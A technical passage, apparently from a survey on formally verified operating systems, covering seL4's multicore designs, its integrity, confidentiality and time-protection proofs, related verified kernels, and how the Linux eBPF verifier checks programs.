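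- **Choosing the next thread:** the 2009 scheduler removed blocked threads from its queues one at a time, so a long run of them could delay everything else. The new scheduler keeps only runnable threads in the queues and takes the first one it finds. The proof must now show that this remains true whenever a thread's state changes.

Comparing typical response times may be unfair to seL4, since a system with hard deadlines depends on the worst case. *To preempt or not to preempt, that is the question* compares seL4 with QNX, a commercial kernel that accepts interrupts almost anywhere, and argues that a polling kernel can achieve a similar worst-case response time.

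The 2012 figures predate many changes to the kernel and the processors it runs on, so designers cannot simply reuse them. Sillitoe (2026) describes a revived timing analysis that covers the complete 64-bit RISC-V kernel but still uses placeholder values for instruction times and loop limits.

### Making every system call short

A kernel can also avoid long delays by having no long operations. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Hyperkernel*, a small Unix-like kernel for a single core. Every system call does a limited amount of work, and the kernel runs with interrupts off.

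The Unix call dup, for example, gives a program a second reference to an open file, and the kernel must search for the lowest unused number to identify it. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free, so the proof does not have to cover a search.

Nelson and colleagues imposed these limits mainly so that a solver could check the kernel. With no unbounded loops, a tool can turn each call into a finite formula, and the SMT solver Z3 can check it without a person supplying loop invariants. They verified 50 system calls and other handlers this way. People still had to write the specification and the invariants on the kernel's data, but not step-by-step proofs, as the seL4 team did. The approach depends on calls running one at a time, so it does not carry over directly to several cores.

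### One lock around the kernel

Switching off interrupts is not enough to prevent concurrency on several cores. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, separates three problems: user programs can interfere with one another, a user program can change memory while the kernel is reading it, and two cores can run kernel code at once.

A big kernel lock deals only with the last of these. A core must take the lock to run most kernel code, and any other core that needs the kernel waits. User programs still run in parallel.

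Von Tessin, in *The Clustered Multikernel* (2012), added such a lock to seL4 by modifying only 40 lines of assembly and no C. To reuse the existing proof, von Tessin proved a general theorem that if a single-core kernel refines its specification, so does a version in which several cores take turns, as long as no invariant links one core's private data to the shared data.

Some of seL4's invariants relate a core's private state to shared memory. For example, each core privately stores a pointer to the thread it is running, while the thread's record is in shared memory. Suppose thread A on core 1 deletes thread B while B is running on core 2. Core 2 now has a pointer to a record that no longer exists, and it will corrupt memory when B next enters the kernel. The kernel lock does not prevent this, because core 2 is outside the kernel when the deletion happens. The problem cannot arise on a single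 core, because B cannot be running while A deletes it.

Fixing this took only 80 lines of C, but it added two thread states and eight polling points, and one new invariant needed a 1,000-line proof. Von Tessin estimated that the whole multicore proof, including proofs about the changed C code that were not yet written, would take about 12,000 lines, compared with 200,000 lines for the original proof.

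Whether one lock is fast enough depends on how often programs call the kernel. If each core holds the lock for s cycles per call and runs for a cycles between calls, the lock is fully busy at about (a + s)/s cores. In *An Evaluation of Coarse-Grained Locking for Multicore Microkernels*, Elphinstone, Zarrabi and colleagues (2016) measured a holding time of about 323 cycles when the cores were on the same x86 chip. With 4,000 cycles between calls, that gives 4,323/323, or about 13 cores. In their tests, such a workload scaled to 14 cores. When the cores were on two chips, the holding time rose to about 600 cycles because the lock's data had to travel further.

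The usual alternative is fine-grained locking, which gives each data structure its own lock so that unrelated calls can proceed together. In the version that Elphinstone and colleagues built, a typical message between programs required four locks. They measured what the locks added to the time for a message when no other core was competing:

| | x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| One big lock | About 3% | 23% |
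| Fine-grained locks | 20% | Over 70% |

These results supported the earlier argument in *For a microkernel, a big lock is fine* (Peters, Danis and colleagues, 2015) that calls to a microkernel are too short for cores to wait long. Klein's *A Concurrency Model for seL4* (2018) describes the seL4 team as still planning around a kernel with mostly one lock. However, in a more recent poster for the seL4 Summit (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that the lock can add around 50% to critical operations. The lock's own overhead is more noticeable when calls are short.

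### One kernel per core

A multikernel runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. In the static version planned for seL4, each copy has its own memory, fixed in advance, and the copies share no data. So no kernel has to wait for another, and each runs the same sequential code as the single-core kernel.

This makes applications harder to write, because the machine looks to a program like several small computers. The kernel's message passing works only within a core, so programs on different cores must communicate through shared memory and signals called inter-processor interrupts. Threads and kernel objects stay on the core where they were created. Von Tessin's clustered design was a compromise in which nearby cores share one kernel and its lock, while distant groups have separate kernels.

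Even with nothing shared between the kernels, the old proof does not simply apply to each copy. It treats a kernel call as a single step, but a program on another core can now change shared user memory while the call is in progress. The proof must show that the kernel does not depend on anything such a program can change. Lewis sets out a plan:

1. Verify the new code, including the calls for sending interrupts between cores, with the existing sequential methods. This was complete by 2024.
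2. List what the separate kernels require of one another, such as never using the same memory, and prove it.
3. Generalise the specification so that it can describe several copies of the kernel.
4. Model several cores whose kernel calls still happen one at a time.
5. Allow the steps of different cores to interleave, and prove functional correctness again.

Each stage provides some assurance, whereas a kernel shared between cores would provide none until most of the concurrency proof was complete. In April 2026, Proofcraft presented its progress on extending the proofs to the static multikernel under a German government research programme. For now, any seL4 system that uses several cores runs an unverified configuration, whether the cores share one kernel protected by a lock or each run their own. Separate kernels also do not close timing channels between cores, because the cores can still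 share caches.

A Riverside Research prototype keeps the kernel on one core. The other cores run only user programs and forward their system calls to that core. This might preserve more of the sequential proof, but the summit abstract presents only a preliminary idea for proving the design correct.

### Restricted tasks in SPARK

Concurrency also matters in programs that run above a kernel. Ada has concurrent tasks built into the language. A program in full Ada can create tasks at any time, abort them and make them wait for one another in many ways. SPARK accepts tasks only under one of two restricted profiles.

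The stricter profile, Ravenscar, takes its name from the English village where a 1997 workshop devised it. The set of tasks is fixed, and no task may end. Tasks exchange data through protected objects, such as this one:

```ada
protected Counter is
   procedure Add_One;
   function Value return Natural;
private
   Count : Natural := 0;
end Counter;
```

Only one task at a time can run Add_One, so the lost additions described earlier cannot happen. A protected object can also have an entry, an operation that makes its caller wait until a condition is true. Ravenscar allows only one entry per object and one waiting task per entry. Because these limits leave little that can vary, engineers can calculate whether every task will meet its deadlines.

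Jorvik, introduced in Ada 2022, relaxes these rules. It allows several entries per object, several tasks waiting at an entry and more complex waiting conditions. This makes programs easier to write, but the timing analysis has to account for the queues.

Under either profile, GNATprove checks that tasks do not share unprotected data, but it proves each task separately. If a task calls Value and gets 5, the proof cannot assume that the next call will also return 5, because another task may have called Add_One in between. A property that depends on the order in which tasks act usually needs a separate argument.

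### Proving code that shares data

Concurrent separation logic extends ownership to data that several threads use. In the counter example, the proof associates the counter with a lock. A thread that takes the lock owns the counter until it releases the lock. No other thread can own the counter during that time, so the proof can treat the load, addition and store as if the thread were alone. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who used this logic for the AI-assisted xv6 proof, explain that a general theorem then combines the separate proofs into one that covers every interleaving. The theorem applies only if all the code, including interrupt handlers, follows the same rules.

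Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) used a different technique in *CertiKOS*, the first functional-correctness proof of a general-purpose kernel with fine-grained locks. They built the proof in layers. The lowest layer is a model of the hardware in which any core can act at any moment. They first proved that the lock code lets only one core at a time access the data it protects. The next layer could then treat a whole locked operation, such as adding a thread to a queue, as a single step. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but if each thread's steps form two locked operations, only 6 interleavings remain. Higher layers combine these operations into larger ones, up to the system calls.

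Li, Li and colleagues (2021) applied a layered proof to existing software in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer. SeKVM, their version of Linux's KVM hypervisor, puts the code that controls access to memory into a small core and leaves the rest of Linux outside it. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even if the rest of Linux is malicious. The proof does not guarantee that a virtual machine will run, because Linux still does the scheduling. It also assumes that changes to memory appear in the same order on every CPU, which Arm processors do not guarantee. A later proof by Tao, Yao and colleagues (2021) removed that assumption.

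More recent projects use Verus, a tool that checks contracts on Rust code with an SMT solver. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used it for *Atmosphere*, a microkernel that supports several cores.

| System | Concurrency in the verified code | Size | Effort | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | Several cores, fine-grained locks | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | About 3 person-years | Functional correctness |
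| SeKVM's core | Several cores, several locks | About 3,800 lines of C and assembly | About 2 person-years | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data |
| Atmosphere | Several cores, one big lock | About 6,000 lines of Rust | Just over 3 lines of proof per line of code | Functional correctness |

Atmosphere's kernel code runs under one lock with interrupts off, so its low ratio of proof to code, though impressive, does not show that fine-grained concurrency now takes little effort to verify. *CortenMM* (2025) is more relevant because it uses Verus to verify the locking protocols and basic operations of a memory-management system in which many cores can work at once, though it does not verify a complete kernel.

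In 2016, Elphinstone and colleagues considered verification infeasible for kernels with fine-grained locks. That objection no longer holds, because CertiKOS, a verified kernel with such locks, appeared the same year. Elphinstone's measurements give seL4 a better reason to avoid them. In a demanding database test on x86, the fine-grained kernel achieved only about 75% of the big-lock kernel's performance until the big lock became the bottleneck. Even if the proof took no effort, seL4 would have reason to prefer separate kernels for programs that can work within their limits.

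## Proving integrity, confidentiality and freedom from timing channels in seL4

A kernel can match its specification exactly and still let one program overwrite another's data. If whoever set up the system gave a network driver a writable capability for a page of private documents, the kernel follows its specification when it lets the driver overwrite them. The specification itself could also be unsafe. A kernel could be functionally correct even if its specification included a call that returns the contents of any address.

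Building on the proof of functional correctness, the seL4 team proved two further properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn data without authority. *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents the confidentiality proof and dates the integrity proof to 2011. The integrity proof has about 10,000 lines and the confidentiality proof about 28,000, both far fewer than the functional correctness proof.

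### Integrity in a system of three components

Consider a system in which Net handles network traffic, Filter checks incoming messages for malware, and Work holds private documents. An access policy specifies what each component may do:

| Component | May write to | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Net | Its own memory, including page 1 | Its own memory |
| Filter | Its own memory, including page 2 | Its own memory and page 1 |
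| Work | Its own memory | Its own memory and page 2 |

Now suppose an attacker takes over Net. In simplified form, the proof that Net cannot change Work's documents has three steps:

1. At the start, every capability in the system fits the policy, so Net has no capability that allows it to write to Work's memory.
2. When Net calls the kernel, the kernel changes only what Net's capabilities authorise it to change.
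3. After the call, every capability in the system still fits the policy.

Steps 2 and 3 also apply to every later call, so Net cannot change the documents no matter how many calls it makes. Step 3 would fail if Filter could pass Net a capability for Work's memory. The policy therefore cannot allow a component to pass capabilities to any component it is meant to be separated from.

Net can still affect Work indirectly. If Filter has a bug, it may copy a malicious message to page 2, which the policy allows. Ruling this out requires a proof about Filter.

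### Confidentiality as noninterference

Integrity does not prevent leaks. Net could make a kernel call whose answer depended on Work's documents, and only Net's own memory would change.

Noninterference deals with this by comparing two runs. Suppose the runs start out identical except that a document contains a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. If everything Net can observe is the same in both runs, Net cannot determine which number the document contains.

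Murray and colleagues state the condition for a single step. For every component p:

```
If    (s₁, t₁) ∈ Step  and  (s₂, t₂) ∈ Step
and   s₁ ∼p s₂  and  s₁ ∼Sched s₂
and   (r ↝ p)  implies  s₁ ∼r s₂
then  t₁ ∼p t₂
```

- s₁ and s₂ are states from the two runs, and t₁ and t₂ are the states one step later.
- s₁ ∼p s₂ means that the two states look alike to p, because everything p may read is the same in both. Sched is the scheduler.
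- r is the component that is running, and r ↝ p means that the policy allows information to flow from r to p.

When Work is running and p is Net, the third line imposes no requirement, because the policy does not allow information to flow from Work to Net. The two states may contain different documents, but they must still look alike to Net after the step. Work therefore cannot use a kernel call to send Net a signal.

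If Filter is running and p is Work, the policy allows a flow from Filter to Work, so the condition applies only when the two states also look alike to Filter. For example, if the states differ only in a part of Net's memory that Filter cannot read, the condition guarantees that Filter's step does not reveal the difference to Work.

This version of noninterference is called intransitive. In a transitive policy, allowing flows from Net to Filter and from Filter to Work would also allow a direct flow from Net to Work, so Net could bypass the malware check. Under the intransitive policy, information from Net can reach Work only through Filter's actions.

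The scheduler needs special treatment because it affects every component. If Work could influence the schedule, it could signal to all the others, so the policy lets no component influence the schedule. The theorem still allows Net to detect that Work has run, because it treats the schedule as public.

### How refinement can introduce a leak

Noninterference compares two runs, so unlike a property stated as a precondition and postcondition, it does not automatically carry over from a specification to a program that refines it.

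Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A version that returns the value of a secret variable refines this specification, because the secret is an integer.

The abstract scheduler described earlier has the same problem because it may switch to any runnable thread. A kernel could run thread A when a secret bit is 0 and thread B when the bit is 1, and still refine the specification. Any program that could tell which thread had run would learn the bit.

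The seL4 team solved this by removing such choices from the specification used for the confidentiality proof, so that the specification determines everything a program can observe. The kernel follows a fixed schedule between domains, the groups of programs that the policy separates. Within each domain, it runs the highest-priority thread that is ready.

### The conditions of the 2013 theorem

The 2013 theorem covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code at the time, running on a single core. It also requires the following:

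- The schedule between domains is fixed.
- DMA is disabled, since a device could otherwise copy data between domains without involving the kernel.
- The kernel delivers no device interrupts to the domains, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly.
- Nobody changes the communication channels between domains while the system is running.

Inside a domain, programs can still allocate memory, exchange messages, pass on capabilities and revoke them.

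The fixed schedule wastes processor time. In one of Murray and colleagues' examples, with the components renamed, Net runs for 2 timer ticks, Filter for 10, Net for 5, Work for 12 and Net for 5, and then the cycle repeats. If Work has nothing to do during its 12 ticks, the processor is idle for more than a third of the 34-tick cycle. Giving that time to Net would reveal that Work was idle.

Until 2026, developers had to compile a single, fixed schedule into the kernel. In June 2026, Proofcraft announced a verified interface, available in seL4 15.0.0, for loading schedules while the system runs. A system can now use long time slices while its virtual machines start up, then switch to short ones so that every domain responds quickly. The choice of schedule can carry information to every domain, so designers should give the right to load one only to a program they trust.

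In August 2026 Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofs already existed for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V.

The proofs still rely on the assumption about DMA devices described earlier. The seL4 Foundation's public list of assumptions does not include the 2013 condition on device interrupts, so anyone who needs interrupts in a system with separated domains should check the formal theorem for the relevant version.

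### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality theorem covers information that the kernel stores, but not information that a program can obtain by measuring time. Suppose an attacker has planted malicious code in Work, and Net and Work take turns on one core:

1. Net reads enough of its own data to fill the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.
2. Work reads a lot of memory to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0.
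3. Net reads its data again and times how long this takes. If Work has pushed the data out of the cache, the reads are slow.

Net has received one bit, although neither component has read or written the other's memory.

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) propose that the operating system should prevent one domain's activity from affecting another's speed. They implemented this, which they call time protection, in an experimental version of seL4. A program can still leak secrets through its own running time, for example by taking longer to encrypt with some keys than with others. Preventing that requires changes to the program.

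**Partitioning shared caches.** A page's physical address determines which part of a large cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". If a cache of size S has w places for each group of competing addresses and the page size is P, there are S/(wP) colours. The 256 KB second-level cache on the Intel processor used by Ge and colleagues has eight places per group, so with 4 KB pages it has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. Giving two domains four different colours each prevents either from pushing the other's data out of that cache.

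The kernel's code also has to be partitioned. When two domains shared one copy of the kernel, Ge and colleagues could send 395 bits per second between them by making different system calls, so they gave each domain its own copy. On the Intel machine, only about 9.5 KB of kernel data per core remained shared.

The operating system cannot partition the small caches inside a core or the branch predictor, the hardware that predicts which instructions will run next, so the kernel has to flush them whenever it switches domains.

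The time a cache flush takes can depend on what the previous domain did, because the processor must first write any changed data back to memory. The kernel must therefore pad every domain switch to the same length of time.

### A padding example

On an Arm processor, Ge and colleagues found that switching away from an idle domain took 27 microseconds on average. Switching away from a domain that had been using the second-level cache heavily took 31. They padded switches to 62.5 microseconds in a related experiment. Treating the two averages as exact times gives:

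| | Previous domain idle | Previous domain using the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the switch | 27 µs | 31 µs |
| Extra wait | 35.5 µs | 31.5 µs |
| Next domain starts after | 62.5 µs | 62.5 µs |

Without padding, the next domain could learn what the previous one had been doing from a 4-microsecond difference in switch time. Padding to only 30 microseconds would still leave a 1-microsecond difference, so the padding must cover the slowest possible switch.

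The padding between domains must cover a system call that is still running when the time slice ends. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) therefore counts the padding from the scheduled end of the slice, and the next domain cannot start until it has elapsed. Choosing a safe padding value requires a worst-case timing analysis, since measurements may miss the slowest case.

With a time slice of 10 milliseconds, a switch of 62.5 microseconds takes up about 0.6% of the processor's time.

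### What Ge and colleagues measured

Ge and colleagues built a sender and a receiver for each channel and estimated how much the receiver learned, on average, from each value sent. The table gives some of their results in thousandths of a bit. The last column shows how large an estimate that random noise could produce without a leak.

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
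|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Intel, timer interrupt | 902 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, length of the switch | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

The interrupt channel shows why the 2013 theorem excluded device interrupts. The sender set a timer to go off during the receiver's time slice, and the receiver learned the chosen time from when it was interrupted. Ge and colleagues closed this channel by letting each domain receive only its own interrupts.

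One Intel channel remained open. Most of the leak came from the prefetcher, which loads data a program is predicted to need. The kernel had no practical way to reset the prefetcher. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the measured leak from 50.5 to 6.4, still above the noise limit for that test.

The Arm results are weaker evidence than they appear. In the test of switch length, noise alone could produce a reading of 237, so a substantial leak might have gone unnoticed. Even a precise measurement covers only the attacks researchers try, which is a good reason to want a proof.

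The protection had a fairly small effect on speed. With half the cache and padded switches, a set of standard benchmarks ran 3.4% slower on average on Intel and 1.1% slower on Arm. The worst cases were 11.1% and 7.1%. The time to send a message between programs barely changed on Intel but rose by 13% to 15% on Arm, mainly because of how that older Arm processor stores address translations. The message tests did not account for time slices, but in a protected system a message to another domain has to wait until the kernel switches domains.

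### Hardware support

Time protection works only if the hardware lets the kernel partition or reset everything that domains share. Buckley and colleagues used an open-source RISC-V processor with an added instruction, fence.t, which resets all the hidden state inside a core. The instruction made the processor 0.4% larger and took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache. The instruction's designers found that it closed every known timing channel on that processor.

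A program on one core can still slow down a program on another if the cores share a memory bus, because mainstream processors cannot divide the bus's capacity strictly enough to prevent this. To confine a malicious program, a system must therefore use only one core or give all its cores to the same domain at any given time. Buckley and colleagues' proof covers only a single core.

The proof work also revealed a weakness in the 2019 design. Ge and colleagues' kernel read all the shared kernel data at each domain switch. They expected this to leave the cache in a predictable state, but Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee such a state unless the exact rules for replacing cached data are known, and manufacturers rarely publish them. Their version of seL4 avoids the problem by partitioning almost all the shared data. The kernel uses the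 small remainder only when switching domains, and always in the same order.

### How far the proof has got

Buckley and colleagues reason about timing without an exact model of the processor, which would be too complex to use even if manufacturers published the details. They use the set of all memory addresses the kernel might access, rather than predicting the order in which it accesses them. If the set is {1, 2}, the proof has to cover every possible sequence of reads and writes to those two addresses. When all the addresses in the set belong to the running domain's part of the cache, no sequence can affect another domain's part.

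The main theorem applies to any kernel that satisfies a version of the confidentiality property, keeps its accesses within the running domain's part of memory, and flushes and pads correctly at each switch. It guarantees that the hardware state a running domain can observe contains no secrets from other domains, so the proof does not have to model how an attacker measures time. The proof assumes that the hardware partitions and resets its state as the model describes.

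Showing that seL4 meets these conditions has been harder. Under the original plan, the specification recorded every address the kernel touched. Reading memory therefore changed the state, which broke many existing proofs that relied on reads changing nothing. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 broken proofs, besides those the team had already repaired. The new plan fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The team then has to prove an invariant that references to kernel objects never lead outside that set.

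The table shows the position in July 2026, as described by Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Definition of time protection for operating-system kernels | Complete since 2023 |
| Conditional theorem | Proved |
| Connecting seL4's abstract specification to the theorem | Complete except for the invariant on addresses |
| Invariant on addresses in the abstract specification | In progress |
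| Time protection for the C code | Open |
| Communication between time-protected domains | Implementation in progress; proof open |

So there is not yet a complete proof of time protection for seL4, even for the abstract specification. Apart from the definition, the rows above the last one cover only domains that are completely isolated from one another. The system with Net, Filter and Work would also need what the last row describes, because its components communicate.

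Even one-way communication can leak information from the receiver to the sender. Net writes messages to page 1, and Filter reads them. Reading the page can push other data out of the cache, so Net can later time its own accesses to the page and learn what Filter did. The kernel's existing notifications have a similar problem, because the time it takes to send one can depend on the receiver's state.

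Sison reports that a 2025 thesis evaluated three ways to protect shared memory on existing hardware. Copying messages between separate pages was slow, reserving part of the cache for shared pages wasted space, and reading data into the cache to reset it still let information leak. The team is now working with a RISC-V design whose last-level cache can flush one partition at a time, and is adding padding to hide how long each flush takes.

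## Checking untrusted programs at load time with the Linux eBPF verifier

Linux often has less than a second to check whether an unfamiliar program may run inside its kernel, whereas the developers of seL4 could spend years on a proof before anyone relied on it. These programs use eBPF, originally short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, to filter network traffic, record what a system is doing and enforce security rules. A developer usually writes one in C or Rust, compiles it to a simple instruction set called eBPF bytecode, and submits it to the kernel. If the kernel accepts the program, it translates the bytecode into machine code and runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a packet arriving.

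eBPF programs run in the processor's privileged mode, so a single bad write could crash the machine or expose another user's data. Linux could check every memory access as it happens, but that would be slow. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that the kernel instead checks each program once, when it loads, so that the program can then run at full speed. The part of the kernel that does this, called the verifier, has to establish that the program ends, uses only memory it is allowed to use, and passes valid arguments to kernel functions. It is meant to be a sound checker, so it refuses some safe programs. It has no specification of the program's purpose, so it can accept a program that gives wrong answers.

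### How the verifier examines a program

The verifier first maps all the jumps in a program and rejects it if it contains instructions that no path can reach. It then simulates the program from the first instruction, using descriptions of possible values instead of actual values. At a conditional jump it follows both outcomes, unless these descriptions rule one out.

Each of the eleven registers has a type. According to *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation, a register can be unwritten, hold a number, or hold a particular kind of pointer, such as one into a packet, the stack or a map (a data store that eBPF programs can share with ordinary programs). A program may not read an unwritten register or use a number as an address. The stack has 512 bytes, according to the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov, and a program may read only the parts it has already written.

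The verifier keeps five descriptions of each number. Four are ranges for its signed and unsigned values, over the full 64 bits and over the lower 32. The fifth records which bits are known. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a number between 2 and 6 whose bits are 01x0, where x is unknown. The bits allow only 4 and 6, so the verifier can narrow the range to 4 to 6.

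The simplified program below uses a byte from a network packet to choose an entry in a 64-byte array stored in a map.

```c
1   if (data + 13 > data_end) return 0;
2   i = data[12];
3   table = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&tables, &key);
4   if (table == NULL) return 0;
5   i = i & 63;
6   return table[i];
```

- Line 1 ends the program if the packet has fewer than 13 bytes. On the path that continues, the verifier records that 13 bytes are safe to read.
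- Line 2 reads one byte, so i is between 0 and 255. Its top 56 bits are zero and its low 8 are unknown.
- Line 3 returns either a pointer to the array or null.
- Line 4 leaves only the valid pointer on the path that continues.
- Line 5 keeps the low six bits of i and clears the rest, so i is now between 0 and 63.
- Line 6 reads an entry between 0 and 63, which is always inside the array.

Without line 5, the verifier would reject the program because i could be as high as 255, even if no real packet ever contained a value above 63. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that unchecked offsets and lengths of this kind were the most common programming mistake, with 24 of 191 cases.

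Masking satisfies the verifier but can change what the program does. If the packet contains 200, line 5 turns it into 8, and the program returns the wrong entry. Replacing line 5 with "if (i > 63) return 0;" would give the verifier the same upper limit and let the program treat 200 as an error.

### Twenty branches and a million paths

A program with twenty independent branches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. The verifier stops after examining one million instructions, counting an instruction again each time it appears on another path. It would therefore reach that limit even if each path added only one instruction.

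Pruning avoids most of this work. When the verifier reaches an instruction it has examined before, it compares the current state with the earlier ones. Suppose it has already shown that the rest of the program is safe when i is between 0 and 63. If another path arrives with i between 0 and 15 and everything else the same, the verifier can skip the rest of that path. If the path arrives with i between 0 and 100 instead, the verifier has to continue. The comparison ignores registers that the program will not read again.

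If the twenty branches leave no differences that matter later, the verifier follows only about 40 branch outcomes. Vishwanathan and colleagues measured the opposite case, where each branch can set a different bit of a register that the program reads at the end. Pruning does not help there because every path produces a different value. The verifier examined 393,224 instructions with 16 branches and reached its limit with 18. Their results for smaller programs fit the formula 6 × 2ᴺ + 8 for N branches, which would give about 6.3 million instructions for twenty branches.

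### How Linux relaxed its restrictions

The first verifier appeared in Linux 3.18 in 2014. For years it refused every loop, which excluded many useful programs (Corbet, 2018, *Bounded loops in BPF programs*). Developers had to tell the compiler to unroll each loop by copying its body once for every pass. This made programs longer and worked only when the number of passes was known in advance. The table, based on *Verifier* and eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, shows how the rules changed.

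| Linux version | What programs could do |
|---|---|
| Before 5.2 | Contain up to 4,096 instructions, with a limit of about 128,000 on the number examined |
| 5.2 | Use a limit of one million for both |
| 5.3 | Contain loops that the verifier can follow to the end |
| 5.6 | Have some functions checked once, separately from their callers |
| 5.13 | Apply a function to every entry in a map |
| 5.17 | Call bpf_loop, which repeats a function up to 8,388,608 times |
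| 6.4 | Use iterators, which supply one item at a time |

Since version 5.3, the verifier has accepted ordinary loops by simulating every pass. A loop with 20 instructions and 100 passes uses about 2,000 instructions of the budget, or more if its body contains branches. A common mistake is to use the length field in a packet's header as the loop's limit. The field is a 16-bit number that can be as high as 65,535, so at 20 instructions a pass the verifier would have to examine 1.3 million instructions, which is over the budget. Limiting the loop to the first 100 bytes solves the problem if the program needs no more than that.

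The newer kinds of loop avoid this cost because the kernel guarantees that they end. With an iterator, the program repeatedly calls a kernel function to get the next item, and the kernel guarantees that the items will run out. The verifier considers both the case where no items remain and the case where there is another, for which it simulates the loop body. If the resulting state matches one it has already examined, more passes would add nothing new. In effect, the verifier has found a loop invariant without help from the programmer.

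Ordinary loops still take a lot of computation to verify. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026) describes a design by the kernel developer Eduard Zingerman meant to reduce this. The design analyses each simple loop before the main check and works out how its registers change from one iteration to the next, so that the verifier can cover many iterations at once.

### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

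The verifier tracks each register mostly on its own, so it can miss a relationship between two of them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, and the second follows it and takes up at most 800 − n, so the two always fit. But the verifier records only that n and 800 − n are each between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives a possible end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

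The verifier can also reject a program because of code that never runs. For example, the known bits may show that a register holds exactly 15 while its recorded range is 0–15. If the program tests whether the register is at most 10, a verifier that uses only the range will follow the "yes" branch and narrow the range to 0–10, which conflicts with the known bits. Older versions then assumed the register could hold any value and kept checking the branch, so an unsafe operation in this unreachable code could cause the verifier to reject the whole program.

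Vishwanathan and colleagues report that a fault of this kind took down the network of an entire Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. The verifier had rejected valid programs from Cilium, the cluster's networking software, after a machine restarted. Linux developers had been fixing individual cases for more than three years. Vishwanathan and colleagues instead have the verifier check whether any number satisfies all five descriptions before it follows a branch. The check jumps to the next number that fits the known bits. If the range is 5–11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12, the next number after 5 is 12, which is too high, so the branch is impossible.

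This added an average of 1.48% to verification time. It also let the verifier accept all five safe programs that Vishwanathan and colleagues had built to trigger the fault. It changed no verdicts on 5,563 existing test configurations, which suggests that the fault rarely causes rejections among programs that developers have already adapted to the verifier. The function that finds the next matching number is now part of Linux.

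Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 verifier refusals that developers had reported or that came from the kernel's own tests, and examined how people had fixed them. In 191 cases the program needed correcting. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the problem lay in the compiler's output (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). These figures do not measure how often the verifier refuses safe programs in general, because the sample contains only published refusals that the researchers could reproduce.

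The verifier checks only bytecode, so the compiler's changes can make it reject a correct program. In one case, a program correctly checked a packet pointer, but the compiler merged two branches in a way that made the verifier treat the pointer as a plain number. The error message identified the later line that used the pointer, not the place where the verifier started treating it as a number. The most common message in the study had nine different causes.

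Developers work around refusals by adding redundant checks, changing compiler settings or rearranging code. They also split large programs into parts that jump to one another through "tail calls". The verifier checks each part separately, so each has its own limit of one million instructions.

### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepts

A mistake in the verifier can let a program corrupt the kernel. Typically, the verifier's description of a register doesn't include the value the register actually holds, so the verifier approves a memory access outside the permitted area. This can happen when developers add a new kind of pointer without updating every rule that should restrict it.

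The verifier is large for such a critical component. According to a merge note in the Linux kernel's history log, its main file has 20,000 lines, more than the entire seL4 kernel, even after developers moved 8,000 lines elsewhere.

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities, mostly from corrections to the Linux source code:

| Component | Vulnerabilities | Share |
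|---|---|---|
| Kernel code that runs or serves eBPF programs | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| Compiler from bytecode to machine code | 222 | 8% |
| Related software outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

The component counts add up to one fewer than the published total. They depend on how developers describe their fixes, and they don't measure how easily an attacker could exploit each bug. Still, they suggest that even a perfect verifier would leave most eBPF vulnerabilities in place. A program the verifier accepts can still pass valid arguments to a kernel function that contains a bug.

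Current Linux kernels normally let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so by default Linux does not rely on the verifier alone to protect it from ordinary users. If an administrator lifts this restriction, ordinary users' programs are still limited to 4,096 instructions (*Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, 2023) and must follow stricter rules on pointers.

The main privilege, CAP_BPF, is broad. Linux calls such privileges capabilities, but unlike seL4's capabilities, they do not refer to particular objects. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and Kogias warn in *KrakenGuard* that a compromised process with this privilege could use eBPF to monitor sensitive activity. The verifier would not prevent this, because it checks whether a program is safe to run, not whether its owner should be allowed to see the data.

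### More precise analysis and verified range rules

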